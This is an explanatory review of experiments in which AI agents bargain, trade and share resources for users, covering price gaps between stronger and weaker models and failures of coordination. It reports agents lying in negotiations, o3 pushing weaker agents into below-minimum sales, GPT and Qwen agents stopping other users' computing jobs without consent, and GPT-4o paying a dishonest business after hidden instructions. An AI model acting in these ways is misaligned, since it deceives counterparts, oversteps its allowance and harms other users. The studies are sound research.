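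GPT-5's advantage disappeared when there were several issues to trade, but the exercises also differed in other ways. The students did the job exercise in their own time, just after coaching on how to handle several issues. In the property exercise, they were always the seller, so GPT-5 may have had the easier role.

In the separate job-offer exercise that measured joint value, pairs of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 agents beat pairs of business students, while pairs of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 agents did worse. With the planning tools, no model did significantly worse than the students.

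### Why o3 won 15,000 negotiations

On 5 December 2026, Yale University featured an analysis of 15,000 negotiations between five leading models, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026). The description matches a tournament that Bergemann and colleagues, four of them at Yale, published in April. The model o3 won the tournament. The table gives each model's average share of the surplus on listings where a deal was possible, counting failed negotiations as zero.

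| Model | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.0% | 54.7% |

When o3 is the seller, it opens with a high price and concedes quickly. Bergemann and colleagues interpret this as price discrimination, which means charging each buyer according to what that buyer will pay. The high opening price leaves room to come down, and a buyer that resists gets a lower price than one that gives in.

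Gemini 2.5 Flash was easy to exploit. As a buyer, it gave up 67% of its remaining margin per round, compared with 47% for o3, and its negotiations were the shortest. These concessions didn't bring it more agreements. Gemini 2.5 Pro did nearly as well as o3 by conceding slowly as a seller. It took 72.6% of the surplus in completed deals but had the lowest deal rate of the five sellers.

The strongest evidence of exploitation comes from listings where no price suited both sides. When o3 was the buyer, sellers accepted less than their minimum in 5.0% of these negotiations. The next highest rate was 0.4%, with DeepSeek-V3 as the buyer. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made more than four-fifths of the below-minimum sales to o3, and copies of o3 made none. The listings and minimum prices were the same for every buyer, so o3's way of bargaining must have caused most of these losses.

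A developer can also train a model to bargain harder. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family to imitate negotiations by DeepSeek-R1, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus but lowered their deal rate. They then trained the models further by rewarding results against GPT-4.1. The deal rate recovered, but the models lost some of the surplus they had gained. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this loss to the reward, which didn't distinguish between walking away from a bad deal and accepting one.

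All five models in the tournament date from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about today's models. The difference between strong and weak bargainers is probably the more lasting result.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how much real people lose when a weaker agent bargains for them. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, what prices they had in mind and how they wanted their agents to bargain. Anthropic turned each person's answers into a prompt for their agent and gave each person a budget of $100. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging platform without consulting anyone.

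Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus runs was real, meaning that participants exchanged the goods their agents had traded. In that run, the agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listings. Participants learned which run was real only after completing a survey about all four.

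The table compares how people did with Opus and with Haiku. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price of the same item when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
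| Satisfaction with each deal (1 to 7) | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

A seller with the better agent gained about 13% of the average price, which was $20.05. Some gaps were much larger. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same person for $38. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku, partly because Opus started with a higher asking price and let several buyers bid against each other.

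If the two price effects simply add up, an item would sell for $5.13 more when Opus sells to Haiku than when Haiku sells to Opus. The effects would nearly cancel when both sides use Opus, with a price only 23 cents higher than when both use Haiku, so having the better model affects the price mainly when the other side doesn't have it too.

The extra deals may be a different kind of benefit, because when Haiku misses a sale that both people would have wanted, its value is lost rather than transferred to the other side. Some of these sales may have gone to another buyer or seller, though, so the total loss is unclear.

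The agents also chose whom to deal with. Anthropic points out that if Opus found more promising partners, the price effects may overstate how much better it bargained. Finding a keener buyer helps the agent's user as much as persuading a reluctant one, but only the persuasion could count as exploitation.

People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. Participants rated deals by Haiku at 4.06 and deals by Opus at 4.05, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results.

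People may still be able to tell the difference. Seventeen of 28 participants favored Opus, and a larger sample might have confirmed that preference. Participants may also have cared more about which goods they got than about two or three dollars. But they ranked the runs after seeing all four results, whereas a customer in a real market would see only one and have nothing to compare it with.

Instructions to bargain aggressively had no clear effect. Claude read the interviews and identified the people who had asked for this style. Their items sold for about $6 more, but these people had also asked for prices about $26 higher on average in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for this, the difference fell to about $1, which could be chance. Aggressive sellers weren't clearly more likely to sell, and aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more on average, also within the range of chance. The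 agents could follow style instructions, since one bargained as a weary cowboy throughout, as its user had asked.

The sample limits all these results. The participants were volunteers from the company that made the agents, trading inexpensive belongings with colleagues. Only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. People also chose their own instructions, so those who asked for aggressive bargaining may have differed in other ways. Companies with more at stake would have stronger reasons to look for weaknesses in a customer's agent.

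*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also found large differences between models in the deals they got for their users, along with overspending and other costly mistakes. Stanford HAI reports that, in retail price negotiations, buyers with weaker agents tended to pay about 2% more than buyers whose agents matched the seller's. That percentage is small compared with the gap in Project Deal, but it can be a large share of the surplus. If a buyer will pay up to $1,000 and the seller will accept $900, an extra $20 is a fifth of the $100 they have to divide.

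### Does lying pay?

Zhu and colleagues also had 13 models negotiate with one another in PieArena and scored the transcripts for lies. The rates below combine three exercises and cover agents without planning tools.

| Model | Lie rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.7% |
| Grok 3 | 16.1% |
| Grok 4 | 11.3% |

Agents that lied more than their partners took more of the surplus. Zhu and colleagues call this association strong. It is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), but it seems small. They estimate that a one-unit increase in the gap between two agents' lie rates goes with an extra 3.23 percentage points of the surplus. If one unit is the difference between never lying and always lying, the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 would correspond to less than one percentage point. Grok 4 also got competitive results with one of the lowest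 lie rates. The estimate doesn't show that lying caused the gains, because agents that lie more may also bargain harder in other ways.

Agents with better reputations tended to get a smaller share of the deal's value. The models' average reputation scores ranged from about 0.55 to 0.65, and an agent that scored 0.1 higher than its counterpart got a share about 2.3 percentage points smaller. This doesn't necessarily mean that agents lost value by behaving well, because getting a one-sided deal may make an agent look worse. These agents also had no later negotiations in which a bad reputation could hurt them, while real businesses often deal with the same customers again.

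Several models lied far more when price was the only issue. The lie rate of OpenAI's o4-mini-high was 6.4% in exercises with several issues and 46.8% in a price negotiation. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 23.3% to 50.4%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent with only a price to discuss has to argue from its costs, its urgency or its other offers, and the other side can't check any of these.

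Tradeable issues may also make honesty more useful, since an agent that lies about its priorities can hide a good trade from its partner. The evidence that less preference overlap encourages deception is indirect, because the exercises differed in their stories and rules as well as in their number of issues.

An agent can also lose out without anyone deceiving it. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 calculated correctly only 5.4% of the time, while GPT-5.2 always did. Most models kept to their reservation values in at least 99% of cases, but Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 did so in only 95.0%. When an agent accepts a deal worth less to it than walking away, an arithmetic error is as plausible an explanation as a clever opponent.

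### Deterring an exploiter

Early language model agents often cooperated well but couldn't protect themselves. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) showed this using a variant of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers compete for territory in Europe. In the variant, a power earns points each year for every supply centre it holds beyond its number of military units. Disarming therefore earns more points but leaves a power unable to defend itself. Agents based on the best models of the time reached high total scores by keeping the peace, but an aggressive player could exploit them.

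To deter an exploiter, an agent has to make exploitation unprofitable, usually by refusing bad deals or retaliating even when doing so lowers its own payoff. Newer models have become better at the simplest form of refusal. For example, flagship models in Liang and Xu's supply-chain study never accepted a contract that lost money.

They are less reliable when a bad offer is still better than no deal. In Wu and colleagues' teamwork tests, flagship models usually gave in to an insistent partner. Those models had instructions to maximise the combined score, so they might stand firmer when bargaining only for their users. But a counterpart that learns it can win by threatening to leave has a reason to keep making the threat. Neither study repeats the board game, where an agent has to anticipate an attack.

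### How hard should an agent press for its user?

In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had been asking law firms how agents should negotiate for people. Colliander writes that the company wanted to understand how lawyers pursue a client's interests while respecting the need for a reasonable outcome. It was also considering how often an agent should check with its user, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid".

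One idea was for the user to sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Colliander compares it to a power of attorney. *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic is also studying what "negotiation norms" models should follow when they deal with each other. The company declined to comment on the Financial Times report.

The argument for pressing hard is that an agent owes its user loyalty. A person who sends an agent to sell a bike expects it to get a good price, and the buyer has an agent too. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a later experiment with book trading, compares agents to American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price for their clients. Some of the cooperative agents in that experiment accepted books their users had ranked lower, so that everyone would get one. A user who hadn't agreed to this could reasonably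 object.

The case for agents bargaining with restraint is strongest when price is the only issue, because every extra dollar for one user comes from the other. Both users may also be customers of the same company, as they were in Project Deal, where Claude represented everyone. If the company makes its agents bargain harder, it helps some customers at the expense of others. Law firms generally avoid representing both sides of a negotiation for this reason.

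The American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers suggest where to draw a line on deception. They forbid lawyers from making false statements of material fact to the other side, but their commentary generally doesn't treat claims about what settlement a client would accept as statements of material fact. By that standard, a buyer's agent could say that it won't go above $80 when its limit is $100, but it probably couldn't invent a competing offer. Researchers who measure lie rates may count both as lies.

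The two sides may disagree less in practice than in principle, because instructions to be ruthless seem to achieve little. They had no clear effect in Project Deal, and in Project Swap they improved results by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing Haiku with Opus had an effect six times as large.

Tough bargaining can still work, since o3 did very well with extreme opening prices. Users also differ in how they want their agents to bargain. One participant in Project Deal asked the agent to be nice because the buyers were colleagues, while another told it to "negotiate hard and lowball at first".

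If the model matters more than the instructions, fairness depends largely on who can get the best model. Michelle Vaccaro, who led the research behind *Advancing AI Negotiations*, told the Financial Times that capable agents could give negotiating skill to people who could never afford a representative. They could also widen gaps if the strongest agents go mainly to the people with the most resources. The cancelling effects in Project Deal suggest that equal access would remove most of the price advantage without making anyone's agent less loyal.

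Anthropic's researchers suggest that agents may need something like the licensing exams that brokers and advisers take, along with a test of whether the agent understands its client. The test of understanding would matter regardless of how hard the agent bargains. In Project Deal, for example, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one the user already owned.

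## What happens when many agents with different users share a market or a resource?

A larger market gives an agent more chances to find a partner whose preferences fit its own. Suppose one person in twenty owns something you want and also wants something of yours. The chance that at least one such trade exists is 5% with one possible partner, 64% with 20 and 97% with 68, the number each agent had in Anthropic's Project Deal.

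A larger market also has more agents competing for anything scarce. Suppose ten people each take one of ten books. If each person's favourite is equally likely to be any of the ten, an average of 6.5 people can have their favourite, but only one can if everyone has the same favourite. Wanting the same scarce thing is an opposed issue, however many agents are involved, so the group does best when tastes differ. Similar tastes are better for the group when everyone can share the outcome, as with a restaurant for a group dinner.

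No experiment seems to have varied only the similarity of preferences among many users. The evidence about preference overlap in large groups is therefore indirect, and much of it concerns problems that arise even when users' preferences are compatible.

### Swapping books

In Project Swap, which Anthropic reported in September 2026, employees in six of the company's offices each brought a book to give away. Claude talked with each person for about five minutes about what they liked to read. An agent then pitched the person's book and bargained with the other agents on an open trading floor, with the aim of getting everyone a book they would enjoy. Each participant also ranked ten books so the researchers could compare that ranking with the agent's.

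The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat. If people's enjoyment of books and the agents' estimates of it both follow a bell curve, we can roughly estimate that an agent with this accuracy that picks its top-ranked book gets about a third of the benefit of knowing its user's tastes perfectly.

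The agents traded well given what they knew, and the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about their users. Most of the experiments in earlier sections could not have revealed this problem, because each agent's prompt contained an exact table of its own points. An agent acting for a real person can misunderstand what that person wants and negotiate a deal that is excellent only by that mistaken standard.

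Poor information about users could also make their preferences look more alike than they are. If two people both mention that they enjoy crime novels, their agents may compete for the same thriller, even though one person would have preferred a history of forensic science. The agents would then face more conflict than their users do. This is a guess, and a longer interview with each user would reduce the risk.

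Anthropic reran every trading floor dozens of times with different versions of the model and the instructions, and found that the model mattered more. Neither change adds to what the users said in their interviews, so asking them better questions might help the market as a whole more.

### More choice, worse choices

An agent benefits from a larger market only if it looks at what is on offer. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market built at Microsoft. In the larger version, 100 agents order food for customers and 300 agents represent restaurants. The customers' agents can search, ask questions, receive proposals and pay. Each customer wants one to three dishes and one or two other features, such as parking or live music.

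The customer's score for an order is

V × F − P

V is what the meal is worth to the customer, P is the price, and F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. V is twice the average price of the dishes. If the dishes cost $20 on average and the agent pays $18 at a suitable restaurant, the customer gains $22. If the customer asked for parking and the restaurant has none, the customer loses $18.

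No customer's order is contained in another's, so tastes vary by design. A customer's score doesn't depend on where the others eat, so the experiment tests how well agents find a match when there is no crowding.

When the software showed each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total. With a keyword search, the stronger models did worse but still beat a rule that chose the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignored the other requirements.

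Agents made worse choices when they saw longer lists of search results. When the number of results rose from three to 100, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (at its minimal reasoning setting) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few restaurants however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its results. The earlier calculation that 68 partners almost guarantee a good trade assumes that the agent can tell which partner offers it.

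The agents also tended to accept the first proposal. Depending on the model and the market, they chose it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. If customers' agents behave this way, a restaurant gains more from faster software than from lower prices, and customers lose much of the benefit of competition.

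All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more thoroughly. Some weaknesses already varied a lot between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly every manipulative business description tested, including fake awards and hidden instructions. With GPT-4o, hidden instructions often diverted all payments to the dishonest business.

### Separate agents or one coordinator

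Crowding matters more when users draw on a common supply. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared two ways of handling the same requests. In one, a single coordinator served every user. In the other, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could send each other messages. The researchers did this in four settings:

- Researchers share an overnight budget for computing.
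- Programmers need their fixes tested and merged before a software release.
- Urgent patients try to get appointments at a fully booked clinic.
- Friends place a group food order or book a trip together.

The requests conflict but leave room for useful compromises. The table shows two Claude models' results in the first three settings, as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
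|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Release queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the group orders, one user made a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. Coordinators honoured it about twice as often as separate agents did.

The users and their requests were identical in both arrangements, so differences in preference overlap can't explain the gaps. The comparison tests the effect of representing people separately, but not whether that effect grows when people's preferences conflict more.

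#### The computing budget

The gap was widest for the computing budget, which 4 to 16 researchers shared. In one example, four researchers had jobs that needed 288 million tokens (the units of text that models process), but the budget was 100 million. Each agent received a message that indicated how important its own user's jobs were by describing their deadlines and what would happen if they failed.

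The best plan depends on how each job creates value. One type of job has ten parts, and the first three provide 63% of its value. Another has two equally valuable stages, and the second can't begin until the first is complete. A researcher with a ten-part job can therefore give up the last few parts and lose little value, which might free enough of the budget for someone else's second stage. This resembles a trade between negotiators who care about different issues, except that the researcher who gives up parts may get nothing in return.

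Separate agents rarely organised such a plan. As teams grew from four to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Teams also used tokens on work they never finished. Messages helped, but no agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs should go first. Teams of Opus 5 agents reached 30% of the best outcome when they could communicate and 7% when they couldn't.

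Some agents dealt with the shortage by taking over. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without their agents' agreement 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher, because the total value of completed work says nothing about whether the affected users would have consented. (Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether there had been consent, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against people's.)

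Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the results at every team size. When the lead had instructions to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator. Each user still had a separate agent, so separate representation did not explain the whole problem.

#### Different causes, different remedies

In the release queue, separate agents also failed to put the most valuable work first. For any two fixes that a team merged, the more valuable one went first in 19% to 49% of cases, compared with 50% for random ordering. The coordinators put the more valuable fix first at least 97% of the time.

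Teams reached 97% of the best outcome once everyone knew the release manager's priorities and a lead told the owner of the last fix to drop out. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead if they knew the priorities, which suggests that they were willing to yield and mainly needed to know who should. But this remedy depends on everyone accepting the release manager's ranking. Users with competing interests may disagree about the ranking, and then their agents would have to negotiate over it.

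To book an urgent patient at the clinic on the same day, an agent had to move someone's routine appointment and rebook that person. Opus 5 agents often chose a later day instead, and Sonnet 5 agents offered alternatives such as a waiting list or advice on self-care. In some scenarios, the facts about a patient arrived over several calls. In these scenarios, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end for 80% of the patients whom Opus 5 teams failed to book.

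More communication didn't always help. Opus 5 agents that could send messages succeeded less often than agents that couldn't (69.5% versus 81.0%), perhaps because both groups could already read the patients' shared notes.

Clear instructions worked better. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to insist on a same-day appointment, to use information from relatives who called, and to finish the booking before ending the call. The success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5. Both teams beat their coordinators, but the coordinators hadn't received the extra instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that separate agents are better.

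In the group orders, the main problem was that the user's special request often did not reach the agent placing the order in time. The request was sent to that agent in at least 94% of the team runs that ended in an order, but it appeared in the agent's conversation before the order was placed in only 47% to 67% of them. The agent honoured 56% to 68% of the requests it received in time and 19% to 36% of the others. In most runs, some agent also changed the order in a way that went against the request.

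The researchers reran the failed cases with a rule in the ordering software that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73.1% of these reruns, against 45.5% without the rule. Allowing only a lead to place the order made almost no difference (47.4%), although a lead had helped greatly with the computing budget. A lead can decide whose work comes first, but it can still place an order before reading a message.

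A coordinator has to see everyone's requests, which people who don't trust one another may refuse to share. It also has to weigh one user's needs against another's, which a personal agent can leave to the negotiation. Outside an experiment, there may be nobody with the authority to appoint a coordinator. Without one, agents may not recognise that they have an ordinary conflict of interest, as when Anthropic's agents with incompatible instructions took each other for saboteurs.

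### When every agent makes the same choice

Agents can crowd each other out even when their users' interests barely conflict. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each of 16 agents one job and the sole goal of completing it on one of two servers. In each of four rounds, an agent could send its job to either server or wait. If a server received more jobs than it could handle, it ran a random selection of them.

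Server B could process two jobs per round. Server A was out of service for the first two rounds and could then process six per round. The status report was two rounds out of date, so it still listed server A as unavailable after the server had recovered, and agents could use the extra capacity only by trying a server that appeared to be broken.

In one test, the researchers sent every agent to B for the first two rounds and then let them choose for the remaining 12. With ordinary instructions or a reminder of the rules, no agent in any group tried A. When agents running Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 were told that A might recover, 99.3% tried it if they received the more detailed of two status reports, compared with 1.4% if they received the compact one.

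The next test began with nine unfinished jobs and one round left. The researchers showed the agents a record of a successful request to A, and every Haiku agent that also had the explanation then chose A. Each agent had drawn the right conclusion, but together they wasted a quarter of the capacity. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of completed jobs is

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

If all nine agents send their requests to A, they complete six jobs and leave B idle, whereas they complete eight if two of them choose B instead. The agents can do fairly well without exchanging messages, since they would complete 7.4 jobs on average if each independently chose B about a quarter of the time.

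Selfishness doesn't explain the waste. If the other eight agents choose A, the ninth has a two-thirds chance of success there and is certain to succeed at B, so a selfish agent that predicted the others' choices would switch. But nine copies of one model with the same information may all make the same prediction. If they all switch, only two jobs get done.

The agents did this in a simpler test with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, in which neither server failed and every agent could see how many requests each server had received. In all 12 groups, all 16 agents chose A first. The ten that A rejected then moved to B, and the eight that B rejected moved back to A. When the agents couldn't see these counts, most tried A again, and the groups finished sooner.

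A weaker response to good evidence could also lead to a better result. After seeing the successful request, 98% of Luna agents with the detailed report chose A, and 17.7% of all jobs missed the deadline. With the compact report, only 74% chose A, and 10.4% of jobs missed the deadline. Some agents with the compact report had failed to act on the evidence, which left them free to use B.

#### Different numbers instead of different goals

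All five models that Ezaki and colleagues tested left capacity unused after seeing the successful request. The researchers then gave each agent a number without explaining its purpose. The agents in a group either all had the same number or each had a different one. Each number appeared equally often in the two conditions.

With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, different numbers spread the requests across the servers, and the groups completed more jobs. Yet the overall share of agents choosing each server hardly changed. Suppose, in a simplified example, that an agent picks A if its number is even and B if it is odd. Nine agents with the same number all choose the same server, so they complete six jobs at A or two at B, for an average of four. If five agents have even numbers and four have odd ones, they complete seven jobs, five at A and two at B. In both cases, about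 half of the choices are A when averaged across even and odd numbers.

The different numbers changed the agents' behaviour but not their preferences. Each agent still wanted only to finish its own job and had no reason to prefer one server to the other. A measure of preference overlap would therefore give the same result in both conditions and miss the improvement.

Differences in goals could sometimes have the same effect. If two users preferred server B, their agents might go there without any numbers. But the agents of two people booking travel for different reasons may still read the same status page and try the same website at the same moment. A market designer who wants to prevent crowding may need to vary what the agents see, or assign them places in a queue, even when their users have different goals.

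### Busier businesses, unchanged wages

In an ordinary market, price changes can sort people by how strongly they want something, without anyone comparing their preferences directly. When a restaurant fills up, for example, it can charge more, and the customers who care least about eating there go elsewhere.

In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) studied whether this happens when language models run the businesses. They modelled a lakeside district of Pokhara, a tourist city in Nepal, with 100 agents and 762 businesses. The agents worked shifts, bought food and talked to each other. Some owned businesses and could change prices and pay wages. Software recorded where every rupee went.

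They compared runs with few tourists to runs with 12 times as many. Each run covered two simulated weeks.

| | Few tourists | Many tourists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses with any sales | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per active business (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items with a changed price | 0.27% | 0.32% | |

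The extra tourists brought more business, but wages barely moved, and neither did prices. Wages fell from 90% of revenue to 20%.

The agents also held on to money they received directly. The researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents, who spent only 3% to 4% of it over almost 13 simulated days. The usual estimate for human households is 20% to 50%.

The town's design probably explains some of this. Owners used the price-setting tool about 18 times per run, out of roughly 28,000 actions by all the agents. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that they built the menus to be slow to change, and that they can't separate the effect of that design from the agents' reluctance to change them. They also didn't test whether reminding owners that they could raise wages would have helped. Two weeks is also short enough that many real restaurants would keep the same menu and wages throughout.

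The agents also had little opportunity to bargain over pay. About 97% of invitations to talk failed, most often because the software limited how many conversations an agent could have at once. The results are therefore better evidence of what agents do when nothing prompts them to renegotiate than of how well they would negotiate wages if they tried.

Longer runs showed that such an economy can change slowly. After two weeks, the ranking of agents by wealth was almost the same as at the start, with a correlation of 0.964. The correlation fell to 0.832 after 12 weeks and 0.752 after 26, though only one run lasted that long. The researchers varied the number of tourists only in the two-week runs, so wages and prices might have responded given more time.

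### Cheaper bargaining and systemic risk

Many trades that would benefit both sides don't happen because arranging them takes too much effort. Agents could improve markets by making these trades easier. In a 2025 chapter, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue that agents could dramatically reduce transaction costs, which are the costs of finding a partner, negotiating and completing a deal. In Project Deal, for example, an agent bought 19 ping-pong balls for $3, a purchase few people would spend an hour negotiating.

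The idea goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing and everyone's rights were clear, people would negotiate an efficient outcome. A factory and its neighbours, for example, would agree on the amount of smoke that gave them the most value in total, and one side would compensate the other.

The experiments support the part of this argument about effort. Agents in Project Deal and Project Swap needed only short interviews to handle trades that people might not have bothered with. With good search results, the customers' agents in Magentic Marketplace came close to the best possible total. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to accept somewhat worse decisions in return for less effort. Project Swap fits that description well, since users spent five minutes on an interview and their agents predicted their tastes only slightly better than chance.

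But when agents in the computing experiment shared a resource, they achieved less than half as much as a coordinator, even though they could contact each other very easily. The experiment doesn't quite test Coase's argument, because the agents drew on a common budget instead of owning shares they could sell. An agent with a minor job had little reason to give way to one with an urgent job, which couldn't buy more time. Separate agents might do much better if they had individual shares and a way to pay one another.

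In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind focus on what could go wrong. They expect a large economy of agents to emerge unplanned and closely connected to the human economy. Problems among the agents could then spread to everyone else, and people with better agents could pull further ahead. They suggest designing such markets deliberately, for example by giving agents equal budgets and letting them bid for scarce resources.

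The server experiment shows one source of this risk on a small scale. The agents all received correct information at once and responded in the same way, which wasted capacity. The loss was modest, and in two models it was smaller when the agents had different numbers. A similar reaction in a financial market could be far more harmful, because selling lowers prices and can trigger more selling. None of these experiments involves borrowing or speculation, so they provide little evidence about how likely a crash would be.

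In the simulated town, a large change in demand stopped at the businesses instead of spreading through wages and prices, which suggests almost the opposite danger. The effect on inequality is also less clear than the fall in labour's share suggests. The Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, stayed at 0.67 for the agents' personal wealth because most of the new money remained in the businesses' accounts. Project Deal provides stronger evidence that better agents widen gaps between people, since the agents' skill affected the prices their users got.

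An auction with equal budgets would address a problem that several of these experiments share. Agents with urgent jobs could bid more for computing time, and those with minor jobs could save their money for later, so nobody would have to rank all the jobs. The agents would still have to bid sensibly. In the double auctions that Erdogan and colleagues ran, most models completed fewer trades when they knew everyone's exact values, because both sides tried to take too much. Agents would also have to know how urgent their users' jobs really are, the kind of information that agents in Project Swap lacked.

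The town experiment is another reason to worry about many agents relying on the same model. When Regmi and colleagues replaced Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B with OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b for every agent, the median agent's wealth fell by 22.9%, and every other outcome they compared also changed. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy. If most people's agents ran on one or two models, an update to one model could change how a whole market behaves, even if no user's preferences had changed.
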